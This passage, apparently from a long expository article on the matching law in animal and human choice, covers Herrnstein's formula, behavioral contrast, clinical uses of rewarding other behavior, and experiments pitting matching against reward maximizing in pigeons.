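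The theory rules out overmatching, which is a strength because the prediction is testable and overmatching is rare. But several possums overmatched slightly in how they divided their time. The account also depends on what counts as a situation. Herrnstein's pigeons worked on one pair of schedules for weeks, and a bird that always faces the same pair can split its pecks 90 to 10 with a complexity of zero. The theory could explain undermatching there only if the bird's situation changed within a session, for instance with the time since it last pecked the other key. When schedules change often, undermatching could also come from averaging rewards over several timescales, as Iigaya and colleagues argue.

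### Can the law fail?

Howard Rachlin, Baum's co-author on the experiment with standing pigeons, argued in 1971 that the matching law is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever animals do. The worry is clearest in the most general form of the law, which Baum (2012), in *Mathematics and Theory in Behavior Analysis*, set out for any number of options. For two options, it reads

B1 / (B1 + B2) = v1 / (v1 + v2)

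where v is the value of an option. To get v, one raises the frequency, amount and immediacy of its rewards, and anything else that matters, each to its own power, and multiplies the results. Suppose a pigeon gives 60% of its time to the right side of a chamber when both sides pay equally. A defender of the law can say that the right side must have more value for the bird. If the only evidence for the value is the choice, then no choice could contradict the law.

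Baum agreed that the general equation may be a tautology, but called it "a useful tautology" that gives researchers a framework for thinking about behavior. He also pointed out that experiments can show why sensitivity or bias differs from 1.

That defense works only if values measured under one set of conditions predict choices under another. The salted barley offers a small test. On equal schedules, four possums made between 60 and 85 presses for barley with 6% salt for every 100 for plain barley. If bias is constant, the lines fitted to the unequal schedules should give the same figures, but they gave between 38 and 68. Every possum preferred plain barley on both measures, and Bron and colleagues found that bias did not change systematically with the reward rate, but the equal schedules did not predict the size of the preference well. Different foods allow a stricter test, since a possum's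 preferences between barley and coconut, and between barley and Coco Pops, should together predict its choice between coconut and Coco Pops.

Some arrangements produce agreement with the law whatever the animal does. The obvious case is exclusive preference, where the animal chooses only one option and so gets all its rewards from it. Experimenters can't plot this case on a logarithmic graph because the choice ratio is infinite.

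Ratio schedules create a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose a bird works on VR 25 on the left and VR 50 on the right. On average, R1 is 0.04 × B1 and R2 is 0.02 × B2, so

B1/B2 = 0.5 × (R1/R2)

This is the generalized law with a sensitivity of 1 and a bias of 0.5, and it holds however the bird divides its pecks. If the bird pecked mostly left one day and mostly right the next, the points would still fall on the line, because the rewards followed the pecks.

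To avoid this, an experimenter can fix the reward ratio in advance. The possums worked on dependent schedules, in which a reward waiting on one lever stops the timer for the other until the animal collects it. An animal that neglects one lever soon stops earning anything, so both levers keep supplying their planned shares. The reward ratio then doesn't depend on the animal's choices, so a line with a slope near 1 is evidence about how it chooses.

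The generalized law has two adjustable numbers, so it is easier to fit than Herrnstein's, but it still predicts a straight line on logarithmic axes. A reliable bend would count against it, which is why the argument over the S shape mattered. The law would also fail if an animal's bias changed with the reward ratio, or if its sensitivity on one set of schedules did not predict its choices on another. The evidence of undermatching already refutes Herrnstein's exact equation as a claim about all animals on all schedules.

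The law has also passed a test it could have failed. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, describe experiments in which one of two similar signals appears on each trial and the animal sometimes earns food for the correct response. Davison and Tustin had proposed that choices follow a separate generalized matching line for each signal, shifted toward the correct response by an amount that grows as the signals become easier to tell apart. McCarthy and Davison held the reward ratio fixed and changed how often each signal appeared. If the animals had tracked signal frequency, they should have shifted toward the response that was correct more often. Their response ratios stayed the same, as the law predicted.

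The generalized law fits some other data poorly. In *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making*, rats with and without brain injuries chose between options that differed in risk. Many of the uninjured rats followed the rewards, but some were indifferent to them and some preferred the riskier option. The law explained 39% of the variance across the uninjured rats and 11% across the injured ones.

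A supporter could reply that a gambling task is not a pair of VI schedules. Kubanek and Snyder note that researchers consistently see strict matching with VI schedules in particular. The reply is fair if supporters say beforehand which tasks the law covers, but if they decide after seeing the results, no evidence could count against the law.

The law also fits behavior that isn't obviously a choice between two options. In a multiple schedule, the experimenter presents two schedules one after the other, each with its own signal, so the animal can't switch between them. In *The generalized matching law as a description of multiple-schedule responding*, McSweeney, Farmer and colleagues reviewed such experiments and found that the equation typically explained 91% of the variance, with a median sensitivity of 0.46 and no typical bias. A good fit alone therefore doesn't show that the animal is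 weighing one option against the other.

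## What happens to one behavior when rewards for other behavior change?

A pigeon with only one key to peck can still choose to do something else. In *On the law of effect*, Herrnstein (1970) proposed that the rate of any response depends on its share of all the reward the animal gets, including reward from activities that no experimenter arranged. He pointed out that even in a bare chamber, an animal has its own itches and irritations to attend to. He derived a formula for the rate of a single behavior by treating everything else the animal does as a second option.

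### A formula for one response

Let B be the rate of pecking and R the rate of reward for it. Be stands for everything else the bird does, and Re for the reward that comes from all of it, which researchers call background reinforcement. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* sets out the two assumptions that the formula needs. The first is that the bird matches:

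B / Be = R / Re

The second is that the total amount of behavior is constant:

B + Be = k

Replacing Be with k − B in the first equation gives B × Re = (k − B) × R, and solving for B gives

B = kR / (R + Re)

The second assumption requires measuring all behavior in a common unit, so a minute of preening counts as the number of pecks the bird could have made in that minute. This makes k the rate at which the bird would peck if it did nothing else.

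Suppose k is 100 pecks a minute, and pecking and all other activities each bring the bird 30 rewards an hour. The bird then pecks 100 × 30/60 = 50 times a minute. Doubling the reward for pecking raises the rate to about 67, because pecking now brings two thirds of all the reward instead of half. If pecking still brings 30 rewards an hour but the reward from other activities triples to 90, the rate falls from 50 to 25.

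Herrnstein needed the background term because without it, his equations predicted that a bird with a single key would peck at the same rate however often food came, since food from that key would always be 100% of its reward. Real animals with only one thing to do are rather insensitive to how often they are rewarded, but their response rate does change.

The formula also explains why the rate of pecking on a single key changes so little with reward. Experimenters had used hungry animals in bare chambers, where food makes up nearly all the reward. If Re, the reward from everything else, is only 5 an hour, doubling the food from 60 to 120 rewards an hour raises the rate of pecking from 92 to 96 a minute. With two keys, Re is the same for both responses, so it cancels out when their rates are compared, and the effect of reward is much easier to see.

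### How well it fits

Herrnstein tested the formula on data that Catania and Reynolds published in 1968. Six pigeons pecked a single key on VI schedules that gave between 10 and about 300 rewards an hour. He chose a k and an Re for each bird, and almost all the points fell on or near the resulting curves. Catania's own equation fitted less well. It predicts that pecking on a single key grows with the sixth root of the reward rate and never levels off, and Herrnstein found that no curve of that type described the individual birds.

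The formula works about as well for people. *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect*, McDowell's 1982 article for therapists, reviewed experiments by Bradshaw, Szabadi and Bevan in which people pressed a button for money on VI schedules. The formula explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in 20 sets of data, with an average of 96%, compared with an average of 90% for nine sets from pigeons and rats.

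These experiments have no independent check on one of the two fitted numbers, Re, which stands for the reward a pigeon gets from everything else it can do in the chamber. In a 1966 experiment, Chung's pigeons earned up to about 2,000 rewards an hour and also followed the curve. But the best-fitting Re was 180 an hour, while most pigeon experiments gave values between 1 and 10. Re is measured in food rewards, so smaller meals would raise it. Still, it's hard to believe that everything else a pigeon can do became at least 18 times more rewarding. Some of that 180 may reflect Chung's unusual schedule.

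A stricter test is to change the other rewards deliberately and see whether the response changes by the predicted amount.

### Changing the other rewards

In 1963, Catania varied the rewards for one behavior while holding the rewards for another constant. His pigeons, like Findley's, pecked one key for food and a second key to change the first one's color and schedule. Herrnstein fitted the data with a k of 75 pecks a minute and an Re of 9 rewards an hour. When Catania kept one color at 20 rewards an hour and raised the other from 0 to 40, the formula predicted that pecking on the unchanged color would fall from 52 a minute to 22. The birds' pecking rates came close to the predicted curve. The same values of k and Re also fitted a series in which the total reward stayed at 40 an hour, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting new values to each series.

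Pecking on the unchanged color fell mainly because of the extra food on the other color, not because the birds were busy earning it. Catania tested this in a second version of the experiment, in which a light showed when food was ready on the other color. The birds switched only when the light came on, so they made about one peck there for each reward. Their pecking on the unchanged color still fell by nearly as much as before.

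People showed the same effect with money. In one of Bradshaw's experiments, the first button always paid 70 rewards an hour, while the second paid from 5 to 211. People pressed the first button less as the second paid more, and the formula explained about 97% of the variance for the two participants whose results McDowell plotted.

The effect also appears when the two sources of reward are never available together. In a 1961 experiment by Reynolds, a key alternated between red and green every three minutes, and pecking it produced food on the same VI schedule in both colors. When he stopped the food during red, the pigeons pecked about 50% faster during green, although the green schedule had not changed. Researchers call this behavioral contrast. Reynolds also showed that the birds did not speed up if food continued during red, even when they got it for not pecking.

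Herrnstein's formula predicts contrast, but too much of it. Suppose each color pays 20 rewards an hour. If both colors' food counted in full, stopping the food on red would nearly double the pecking on green when Re was small. An increase of 50% would need an Re of 20, which is well above the usual range. Herrnstein's solution was to let only a fraction m of the food from the other period count:

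B1 = kR1 / (R1 + mR2 + Re)

When m is 1, the two schedules interact as fully as two keys side by side, and when m is 0, they don't interact at all. The equation fits Reynolds's result only if m is between about 0.55 and 0.75, but other experiments that Herrnstein analyzed gave values as low as 0.1. He had to estimate m from each set of results, so the equation is better at describing the strength of contrast than at predicting it.

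The matching law predicts, surprisingly, that a bird on a variable-interval (VI) schedule will peck more slowly if the schedule alternates with an identical one than if it runs alone, because the second schedule adds to the reward available from other sources. In unpublished work by Herbert Terrace, four pigeons first worked on a VI 60 s schedule with one signal. He then alternated this signal with a new one that gave rewards at the same rate. All four birds then pecked more slowly during the original signal, by about 30% on average.

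### Is the ceiling really constant?

In Herrnstein's theory, k depends on the response, not the reward. A bird can peck only so fast, and better food should bring it closer to that limit without changing the limit. If so, researchers can treat k as the animal's physical capacity and Re as a measure of how much it wants the reward compared with everything else. This is a common interpretation, according to the study of hyperactive rats.

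To test the assumption that k stays constant, an experimenter has to measure a whole curve for one kind of reward, change the reward's value, and measure the curve again. McDowell and Dallery (1999), in *Falsification of matching theory*, did this with five rats that pressed levers for water, and found that the estimated k changed with how thirsty the rats were. Dallery, McDowell and Lancaster (2000), in *Falsification of matching theory's account of single-alternative responding*, had eight rats press for sugar water of different strengths, with eight VI schedules at each strength. Herrnstein's formula fitted the curves well. The estimated k stayed roughly constant over the range of strengths that Heyman and Monaghan had used, but it varied when the experimenters included weaker solutions.

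These results explain how the formula could fit so well for so long while one of its assumptions was wrong. Each curve has the right shape, and the problem appears only when someone compares curves across a wide range of rewards. McDowell's 1982 review includes similar but weaker evidence. Two people with manic and depressive episodes pressed buttons for money, and their estimated k was higher than normal in mania and lower in depression. The value of money may have changed for them, but people may also move faster or slower in those states, which Herrnstein's theory allows.

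McDowell concluded that the original theory is untenable. Apart from the problem with k, the formula starts from exact matching between the measured behavior and everything else, while animals often undermatch or show a bias. He favors a version that starts from the generalized matching law. Replacing B/Be = R/Re with B/Be = b × (R/Re)^a and keeping the total at k gives

B = kR^a / (R^a + Re^a/b)

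When a and b are both 1, the new formula is the same as Herrnstein's. McDowell argues that the new formula predicts that researchers who use Herrnstein's will find that k changes.

In an invented example, a rat follows the new equation with a ceiling of 100 presses a minute and a sensitivity of 0.8, and the term Re^a/b is 5 for strong sugar water and 50 for weak. At 20 and 180 rewards an hour, the rat would press 69 and 93 times a minute for the strong solution, and 18 and 56 times for the weak one. Herrnstein's formula can exactly fit either pair of rates, but its ceiling, k, must be 97 for the strong solution and 76 for the weak one. A researcher using it would conclude that the ceiling had fallen, although it was 100 throughout.

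The new version has an extra adjustable number to fit, so a better fit by itself proves little. It also can't separate bias from background reward in data from a single response, because b and Re appear only in one combined term. McDowell acknowledged that researchers had not studied it extensively. The argument continued when Caron (2013), in *On the empirical status of the matching law*, criticized McDowell's review of the field. McDowell (2013) replied in *Understanding matching theory and its application to data* that Caron had called several of his analyses unsystematic or unreliable, and that the criticisms rested on mistakes.

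### Weakening a behavior by rewarding something else

Under both versions of the formula, increasing the reward for other things reduces a behavior even if its own reward stays the same. This gives people another way to reduce an unwanted behavior, besides the usual ones of no longer rewarding it or punishing it. The table shows how far various changes would reduce a behavior that starts at 50 responses a minute, with k at 100. The last column uses a sensitivity of 0.8 and no bias.

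| Change | Reward for the behavior, per hour | Other reward, per hour | Responses per minute, Herrnstein's formula | Responses per minute, generalized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Halve the behavior's own reward | 15 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Triple the other reward | 30 | 90 | 25 | 29 |
| Raise the other reward ninefold | 30 | 270 | 10 | 15 |
| Stop the behavior's own reward | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

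Rewarding other behavior never brings the rate of the original behavior to zero, and each further cut of the same size takes more added reward than the last. Under Herrnstein's formula, reducing the behavior to a fifth of its original rate takes 270 other rewards an hour. Under the generalized version, it takes about 470.

McDowell used this approach with a 22-year-old man with a mild intellectual disability, whose defiant behavior often escalated and sometimes ended in assault. His parents' attention seemed to be rewarding the defiance. Withdrawing that attention might have provoked an assault, and the parents were reluctant to enforce time-outs. So McDowell rewarded behavior unrelated to the defiance. The man earned points for personal hygiene, job tasks and schoolwork, and could exchange the points for money.

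Before treatment, the man had an escalating episode almost every day. During the first eight weeks of treatment, the episodes fell by about 80%, to roughly one a week. For the next six weeks, he also lost points for defiant behavior, but this did little to reduce the episodes further.

The formula predicts this result, but the evidence comes from one person, and McDowell didn't report withdrawing the points to see whether the episodes returned. He also gave no reward rates. If Herrnstein's formula held exactly and the parents' attention didn't change, the total reward in the man's life, measured by its effect on him, must have risen fivefold. That could happen if his days had offered little reward before, but nobody measured it.

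Ayllon and Roberts used a better design in a 1974 experiment, because they introduced the rewards, withdrew them and then brought them back. They gave five fifth-grade boys points for correct answers on reading tests and recorded how often the boys were disruptive. Disruption dropped when the boys could earn points, and the researchers did not tell the teacher how to respond to it. McDowell treated the classroom as a choice between two activities, in which the points raised the reward for reading. His account assumes that the rewards for disrupting the class, such as attention, stayed the same.

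Therapists often call this method reinforcing an incompatible response, and explain that it works because a child can't be out of his seat while he is doing arithmetic at his desk. McDowell thought this explanation was wrong, since the child can stop working and get up at any moment, just as a pigeon can leave one key for another. He thought the outcome depends on how much reward each activity brings. If arithmetic brings little more reward than wandering around, the treatment may fail even though the child can't do both at once.

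Free rewards, which don't depend on any particular behavior, also count toward Re, so they should weaken the unwanted behavior too. McDowell suggested that unconditional warmth from a therapist might work this way, provided it is independent of the problem behavior. But free rewards should also weaken everything else the person does in that setting, including behavior the therapist wants to encourage.

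The same reasoning applies to increasing a wanted behavior. Suppose the behavior earns 30 rewards an hour while other sources provide 90, and it occurs 25 times a minute. Adding 30 rewards an hour for the behavior raises its rate to 40 times a minute. Shifting 30 rewards an hour to it from the other sources instead raises the rate to 50, without increasing the total. McDowell expected redistribution to be especially useful in settings that already offer a lot of reward, where adding more has little effect.

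The matching law also makes some apparent side effects of treatment predictable. In a 1972 study that McDowell cites, teachers stopped rewarding a boy's conversation with his teacher, and he began to talk more with other children. The reward for talking with the children had not changed, but it had become a larger share of his total reward.

### Outside the laboratory

In most of these cases, nobody measured the rewards, but McDowell did for an 11-year-old boy who scratched himself until he was injured. An earlier study had shown that his family's reprimands were reinforcing the scratching. Before any treatment, McDowell measured the rates of scratching and reprimands during four periods of 20 to 30 minutes while the family watched television. Herrnstein's formula explained more than 99% of the variance, with a k of 256 scratches an hour and an Re equivalent to 50 reprimands an hour.

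With only four points, the close fit is weak evidence, and the direction of cause is unclear. The reprimands may have encouraged the scratching, but a family will also reprimand a boy more when he scratches more. McDowell noted that Re was far higher than the 6 to 10 an hour found for people pressing buttons in a small bare room, and took this as a sign that a living room offers more rewards from other sources. The comparison is loose, since one figure is measured in reprimands and the other in payments.

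Different kinds of reward cause a more serious difficulty. The formula adds all rewards together, which makes sense when both options give grain, but McDowell warned that it may need changes when the rewards cannot replace each other. For example, an animal with more free water may eat more and so work harder for food, but the formula predicts that it will work less. McDowell later wrote in *Two modern developments in matching theory* (1989) that most choices in natural human surroundings probably involve different rewards, different behaviors or both.

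In animal training, suppose a dog jumps up at visitors because they pay attention to it. A trainer might advise the owner to leave the visitors' attention alone and reward the dog generously with food for lying on a mat. The formula predicts less jumping, but this extrapolates from experiments with pigeons and rats in chambers and with people earning money or points. If the dog wants company more than food, the two rewards may not be interchangeable, and the treats may do little. The owner should also avoid giving the food right after a jump, since that could reinforce jumping. The prediction that jumping will decrease is safer than any estimate of how much, because nobody knows the dog's Re or how many treats would match a visitor's attention.

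## Does matching earn the animal as much as it could?

A pigeon that matches on two VI schedules collects nearly all the food they offer, so a natural explanation of matching is that it gets the animal the most food. In 1976 Howard Rachlin and his colleagues proposed that animals behave as if they were maximizing their overall rate of reward. If so, they should stop matching whenever dividing their behavior differently would earn more reward. Herrnstein and others thought that animals match even when doing so earns them less food. Experimenters couldn't decide between the two views with Herrnstein's original pair of VI schedules, because they needed schedules on which matching and maximizing predict different choices.

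### Why two interval schedules can't decide it

Suppose that rewards become available on a key at a rate of λ per second, and that a bird pecks the key at random moments, p times a second on average. After each reward, it takes 1/λ seconds on average for the next one to become available, and another 1/p seconds before a peck happens to collect it. The average time between rewards is therefore 1/λ + 1/p, and the bird collects

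λp / (λ + p)

rewards a second. Dividing by p gives the return, or rewards per peck:

λ / (λ + p)

The return is an average over all the bird's pecks. Whether the bird should peck the key more often depends on how much reward one extra peck would add. Differentiating the first formula with respect to p gives

λ² / (λ + p)²

which is the square of the return. If a key gives 0.1 rewards per peck, an extra peck adds only 0.01, because it mostly collects food that a later peck would have collected anyway.

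A bird with a limited number of pecks earns as much food as it can when moving a peck from one key to the other no longer helps, because an extra peck would add the same amount on both keys. On two VI keys, the squares of the returns are then equal, so the returns are equal too, as the matching law requires. A bird that maximizes its food on two VI schedules will therefore also match. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2025) derives the same result for animals that sample at random, and it holds however the intervals on each schedule vary around their average.

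The next table applies the formula to a bird that pecks once a second, with VI 60 s on the left and VI 180 s on the right.

| Share of pecks on the left key | Rewards per hour from both keys |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59.0 |
| 95% | 77.0 |
| 75% (matching) | 78.3 |
| 50% | 77.8 |
| 25% | 76.1 |

Matching earns the most, but a bird that splits its pecks evenly between the keys loses less than 1% of its food. Even a bird that pecks the poorer key three times as often as the richer one loses less than 3%.

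Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, used this flatness to argue against maximizing. He considered a bird that pecks 100 times a minute on VI 3-minute and VI 6-minute schedules and loses some food through slow switching. The bird would earn at most 29.56 rewards an hour by matching and 29.51 by pecking both keys equally. Chance alone makes the hourly total vary by about five rewards either way. The bird would therefore need hundreds of hours to find out which division earned more, but many animals start to match within a session or two.

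Telling the two keys apart is much easier. In an hour, the poorer schedule delivers 10 rewards, give or take 3, and the richer one 20, give or take 4. An animal that compares the keys can therefore match quickly, while one that tries out different divisions and compares the totals cannot. So pigeons are unlikely to match by monitoring their total food, but natural selection could still have favored a matching rule because it usually earned plenty of food.

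Shimp proposed another form of maximizing, called momentary maximizing, in 1969. The animal makes whichever response is most likely to be rewarded at that moment, without considering the total reward. Kubanek and Snyder note that this rule also leads to matching on two VI schedules.

### Two ratio schedules

On two variable-ratio schedules, a bird earns the most by pecking only the key with the smaller ratio. Herrnstein and Loveland (1975), in *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules*, found that pigeons usually but not always did this. When the two ratios were equal, any division of pecks earned the same amount.

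These results fit maximizing and the matching law equally well. A bird that pecks only one key always satisfies the matching law, because that key gets all the pecks and gives all the rewards. When the two ratios are equal, a peck on either key earns the same on average, so any split of pecks fits the law. The experiment is evidence against the idea that pigeons spread their pecks in proportion to each key's chance of reward per peck. On VR 25 and VR 50, such a bird would give the poorer key a third of its pecks, which would violate both the matching law and maximizing.

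Exclusive preference for either key satisfies the matching law, so the law can't explain why most of the birds settled on the better one. Melioration, in which an animal shifts its choices toward the option that currently gives the higher return, would lead them to the better key.

### A small example in which the rules disagree

Prelec opened his 1982 paper with an imaginary experiment in which matching, momentary maximizing and overall maximizing lead to different behavior. A person repeatedly chooses between A and B for money. Each choice of A has a 3% chance of paying. On every trial, there is a 2% chance that a reward becomes available at B, and it stays available until the person chooses B. B's chance of paying is therefore 2% on the trial right after the person chooses it. The chance rises to about 4% if the person chooses A once in between, and it keeps rising the longer the person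 stays away from B.

| Rule | What the person does | Rewards per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Overall maximizing | Chooses A twelve times, then B once | 4.55 |
| Momentary maximizing | Alternates between A and B | 3.48 |
| Matching | Chooses B often enough that it pays on 3% of its trials | 3.00 |

Right after choosing B, the momentary maximizer picks A, because B's chance of reward is only 2% and A's is 3%. One trial later B's chance has risen to 4%, so it returns to B. The overall maximizer waits until B's chance is about 23%. It loses almost nothing by waiting, since a reward on B never disappears and every trial spent on A has its own 3% chance. The matcher chooses B so often that B's average chance of reward per choice falls to 3%, the same as A's. A matcher that chooses at random picks B on about two trials in three and earns exactly as much as it would by never choosing B.

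Prelec compared this to eating lunch at a restaurant with only two dishes. One is ordinary and equally pleasant every day, while the other is exotic and more enjoyable the longer the diner has gone without it. A diner could always order the dish that appeals more that day, or could hold off on the exotic dish to enjoy it more in the long run. A matcher would order the exotic dish so often that, on average, it was no more enjoyable than the ordinary one. Prelec thought each of these rules was defensible, so experiments had to show which one animals follow.

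### Pairing an interval schedule with a ratio schedule

A VI schedule on one key and a VR schedule on the other recreate Prelec's example for a pigeon. Suppose a bird pecks once a second and can choose between VI 40 s and VR 25. Every peck on the VR key earns 0.04 rewards on average, and so does every extra peck. On the VI key, λ is 1/40, or 0.025, and an extra peck adds the square of the return. The bird earns the most when the two extra amounts are equal:

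[0.025 / (0.025 + p)]² = 0.04

This makes the return on the VI key 0.2, so p is 0.1. The bird should give the VI key 10% of its pecks. Matching requires the returns themselves to be equal:

0.025 / (0.025 + p) = 0.04

This gives a p of 0.6, or 60% of the pecks.

| Share of pecks on the VI key | Rewards per hour, VI | Rewards per hour, VR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| 5% | 60 | 137 | 197 |
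| 10% (maximizing) | 72 | 130 | 202 |
| 30% | 83 | 101 | 184 |
| 60% (matching) | 86 | 58 | 144 |
| 100% | 88 | 0 | 88 |

The matching bird earns 29% less than it could. Raising the VI key's share of pecks from 10% to 60% gains the bird 14 rewards an hour on that key but loses it 72 on the VR key. At 60%, the average peck on either key earns 0.04 rewards, but one more peck adds only 0.0016 on the VI key, compared with 0.04 on the VR key.

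The bird would also earn 144 if it ignored the VI key. Prelec showed that this always happens when a matching animal keeps responding on a VR schedule. Matching makes the average return per peck the same on both keys, and the VR schedule fixes that return, so the total depends only on the VR schedule and the number of pecks. If the experimenter improves the VI schedule from 40 to 30 seconds, the best possible total rises from 202 to 221, but the matching bird puts 80% of its pecks on the VI key and still earns 144.

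A maximizing bird's choices can also look like matching. Prelec proved that, for a broad family of schedules, maximizing produces a biased version of the matching law. In the example, the maximizer's bias toward the VR key is 5, the square root of the ratio requirement of 25. Both theories predict a straight line on logarithmic axes, so distinguishing them requires measuring how strongly the birds favor the VR key.

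### What the pigeons did

In *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, Herrnstein and Heyman (1979) gave four pigeons a choice between a variable-interval (VI) key and a variable-ratio (VR) key. The birds came close to matching, with a bias toward the VI key in time spent and toward the VR key in number of pecks. The two measures differed because the birds consistently pecked faster on the VR key.

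According to Prelec, the bias in pecks toward the VR key was about 1.8. On VR 30, which the experiment used in several conditions, the square-root rule predicts a maximizer's bias of about 5.5. Slow switching makes the VI key less profitable to visit. If switching takes as long as three pecks, which Prelec thought plausible, the predicted bias falls to 3.2. Switching would have to take as long as about nine pecks for the prediction to fall to 1.8. The bias in time is harder to reconcile with maximizing, because it is in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Prelec reports that the birds gave up about 60 rewards an hour on average, or 30% of their total.

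He also used the data to test whether the total stays constant. In three conditions, the experimenters combined VR 30 with VI schedules that offered 90, 120 and 240 rewards an hour. Two of the birds gave the VR key 37% and 61% of their pecks, and they averaged 269, 249 and 271 rewards an hour in the three conditions. Their total barely rose between the first condition and the last, although the VI schedule offered 150 more rewards an hour. A bird that had kept its original division of pecks would have collected much of the extra food. The other two birds gave the VR key only 5% and 15% of their pecks, so their totals rose with the VI schedule, as one would expect. The evidence for a constant total therefore comes from two birds.

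The close fit to matching is weaker evidence against maximizing than the lost food is. The thesis *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* simulated birds with many different preferences between the two keys, and matching appeared with every preference. This could happen if a bird stays on each key for a long time. The VI key then delivers food at a nearly steady rate while the bird is there, much as a VR key does, so the rewards on each key increase with the pecks there. But however matching came about, a bird that passes up 30% of the available food is not maximizing food.

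James Mazur tested the two theories in 1981 without a VR schedule. His pigeons pecked two keys that occasionally produced a short blackout, sometimes with food. A single timer set up the blackouts, assigned each one at random to one of the keys, and restarted only after the bird had collected it. Mazur varied how often each key's blackouts included food. A bird that neglected the poorer key would eventually leave a blackout waiting there, which stopped the timer for both keys. The birds would therefore have earned the most food by pecking both keys equally, even when one rarely gave food. Instead, they shifted strongly toward the key that gave more food, roughly as matching predicts, so they earned less food than they could have.

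The loss in such an arrangement depends on how the bird switches between keys. Suppose the timer averages 45 seconds, and blackouts include food every time on one key and 10% of the time on the other. A bird that pecks once a second and matches by choosing a key at random for each peck gives the poorer key 9% of its pecks and loses only about 8% of its food. A bird that stays on the better key for long runs loses much more.

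Prelec also argued against maximizing using experiments with a single key. One of Catania and Reynolds's pigeons pecked 72 times a minute on a VI 5.4-minute schedule, even though an extra peck there earned only about 1/150,000 of a reward. If the bird was maximizing, it had no better use for the extra effort in the chamber, so it should also have pecked 72 times a minute on a VR 150,000 schedule, which is absurd. Using typical values from the same pigeons, Prelec calculated that a matching bird would stop responding at about VR 500, while a maximizing bird would continue until about VR 100,000. One of those values, the number of pecks effectively lost to slow switching on a VI schedule, was an educated guess of three, but even a value of ten puts the maximizing bird's stopping point near VR 28,000.

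### Does rest count as a reward?

The maximizers replied that these calculations counted only food. Pecking takes effort, and a bird can also spend its time preening or resting, which Rachlin and his colleagues called leisure. They argued in 1980 that a ratio schedule leaves a bird less leisure for the same amount of food, so a bird that values leisure should favor the interval schedule.

The difference in effort can be large. On VI 40 s, a bird that pecks once every ten seconds earns 72 rewards an hour for 360 pecks. On VR 25, the same 72 rewards take 1,800 pecks. A bird given only one of these schedules could rest far more on the VI.

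Prelec answered that leisure affects how much a bird pecks, but not how it should divide its pecks between two keys. Moving one peck from the VI key to the VR key changes how much food the bird gets, but not how many pecks it makes or how much time it has for leisure. So whatever value the bird places on food, leisure and effort, it should keep moving pecks until an extra one adds the same amount of food on both keys. This condition doesn't depend on the value of leisure, so it still gives 10% in the worked example.

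The argument assumes that a peck takes the same time and effort on either key. This may not be true, because Herrnstein and Heyman's birds pecked faster on the VR key. If faster pecking only saves time, a maximizer should favor the VR key even more. If it is also more tiring, the birds may be maximizing after all, but defenders of maximization would need to measure the effort separately rather than choose whatever value makes their theory fit.

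Green, Rachlin and Hanson tried to remove leisure from the experiment in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* (1983). They replaced the VI timer with a second count of pecks. Pecks on one key advanced only that key's schedule, while pecks on the other key advanced both. The other key corresponded to the VR key in the standard arrangement, where rewards on the VI key continue to become available while the bird pecks the VR key. But a bird that rested gained nothing, because neither schedule advanced without pecks.

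Maximizing predicts a strong preference for the key that advances both schedules, and the pigeons did prefer it. Their choices fell between the matching and maximizing predictions, so neither theory was exactly right. But the result supports the complaint from defenders of maximizing that the standard VI-VR experiment was a poor test, since the birds moved toward a division of choices that earned more rewards once they no longer benefited from resting.

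A later paper from the maximizing side, *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988), attributed the remaining gap to timing. A peck on the VI key can bring food at once, but it leaves less food for the bird's next visit. An animal that gives little weight to later rewards will therefore visit the VI key too often. If it ignored the later loss entirely, it would move pecks to the VI key until the returns from the two keys were equal, which is matching. Sakai and Fukai later proved a similar result for learning algorithms that leave out the effect of past choices on the next reward.

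The 1988 paper concluded that matching and maximizing are compatible ways of describing the same behavior. This reconciles the theories but makes maximizing harder to refute. If theorists can freely choose how steeply an animal discounts delayed food, they can describe many failures to maximize food as maximizing discounted food. Prelec (1983) noted that supporters of either theory can keep rescaling rewards and responses in more elaborate ways. He maintained that the problems for maximizing did not come from his simple assumptions about value, and that they also apply to theories in which the animal maximizes any general measure of utility. To test the discounting version, experimenters would need to measure how steeply a bird discounts food in one experiment and use that figure to predict its choices in another.

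### Teaching pigeons to do better than matching

In 1995 Gene Heyman and Lawrence Tanz asked whether pigeons could learn to depart from matching if doing so earned them more food. They kept a running record of how each bird had divided its last few hundred pecks. Pecks could earn food only while this division differed from matching by a required amount, which they gradually increased.

At first, the birds had no signal to show whether their recent pecks met the requirement. They learned to make small departures from matching, but when larger ones were required they earned less and less food and eventually stopped pecking. In a second experiment, the light in the chamber was white when the bird's recent pecks met the requirement and blue when they did not. With this signal, the experimenters could move the birds' choices as far from matching as they liked.

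This shows that pigeons can divide their pecks in a way that earns more food than matching does if a signal in the chamber shows when they are doing so. An ordinary VI-VR pair has no such signal, so the bird must work out from irregular rewards how its choices over the last few minutes affect its total. But the birds may have learned only that pecks earn food when the light is white and that certain patterns of pecking turn it white, without learning to track their overall rate of reward.

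### When is matching the best policy?

Guo and Hermundstad focused on the role of the environment. They modeled a forager that samples each option at random moments, at a fixed average rate, without remembering when it last visited. Its total sampling rate is limited. They asked which division of samples collects the most reward, and whether that division equalizes returns across the options.

Whether matching earns the animal as much as it could depends on how resources come back. On a variable-interval (VI) schedule, the next reward starts to become available only after the animal has taken the last one. Rain refills a pail whether or not anyone empties it. Each visit to a beehive disturbs the bees and makes them start over, even if the visitor found no honey.

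For options that all behave like the shelf, matching is always the best policy for this forager. For several pails or several hives, matching is best when their refill times vary in the same way around their averages, even if some refill much faster than others. If the options are of different kinds, the best division usually differs from matching. One exception is when refills happen at random with the same chance at every moment, because the three kinds then behave alike.

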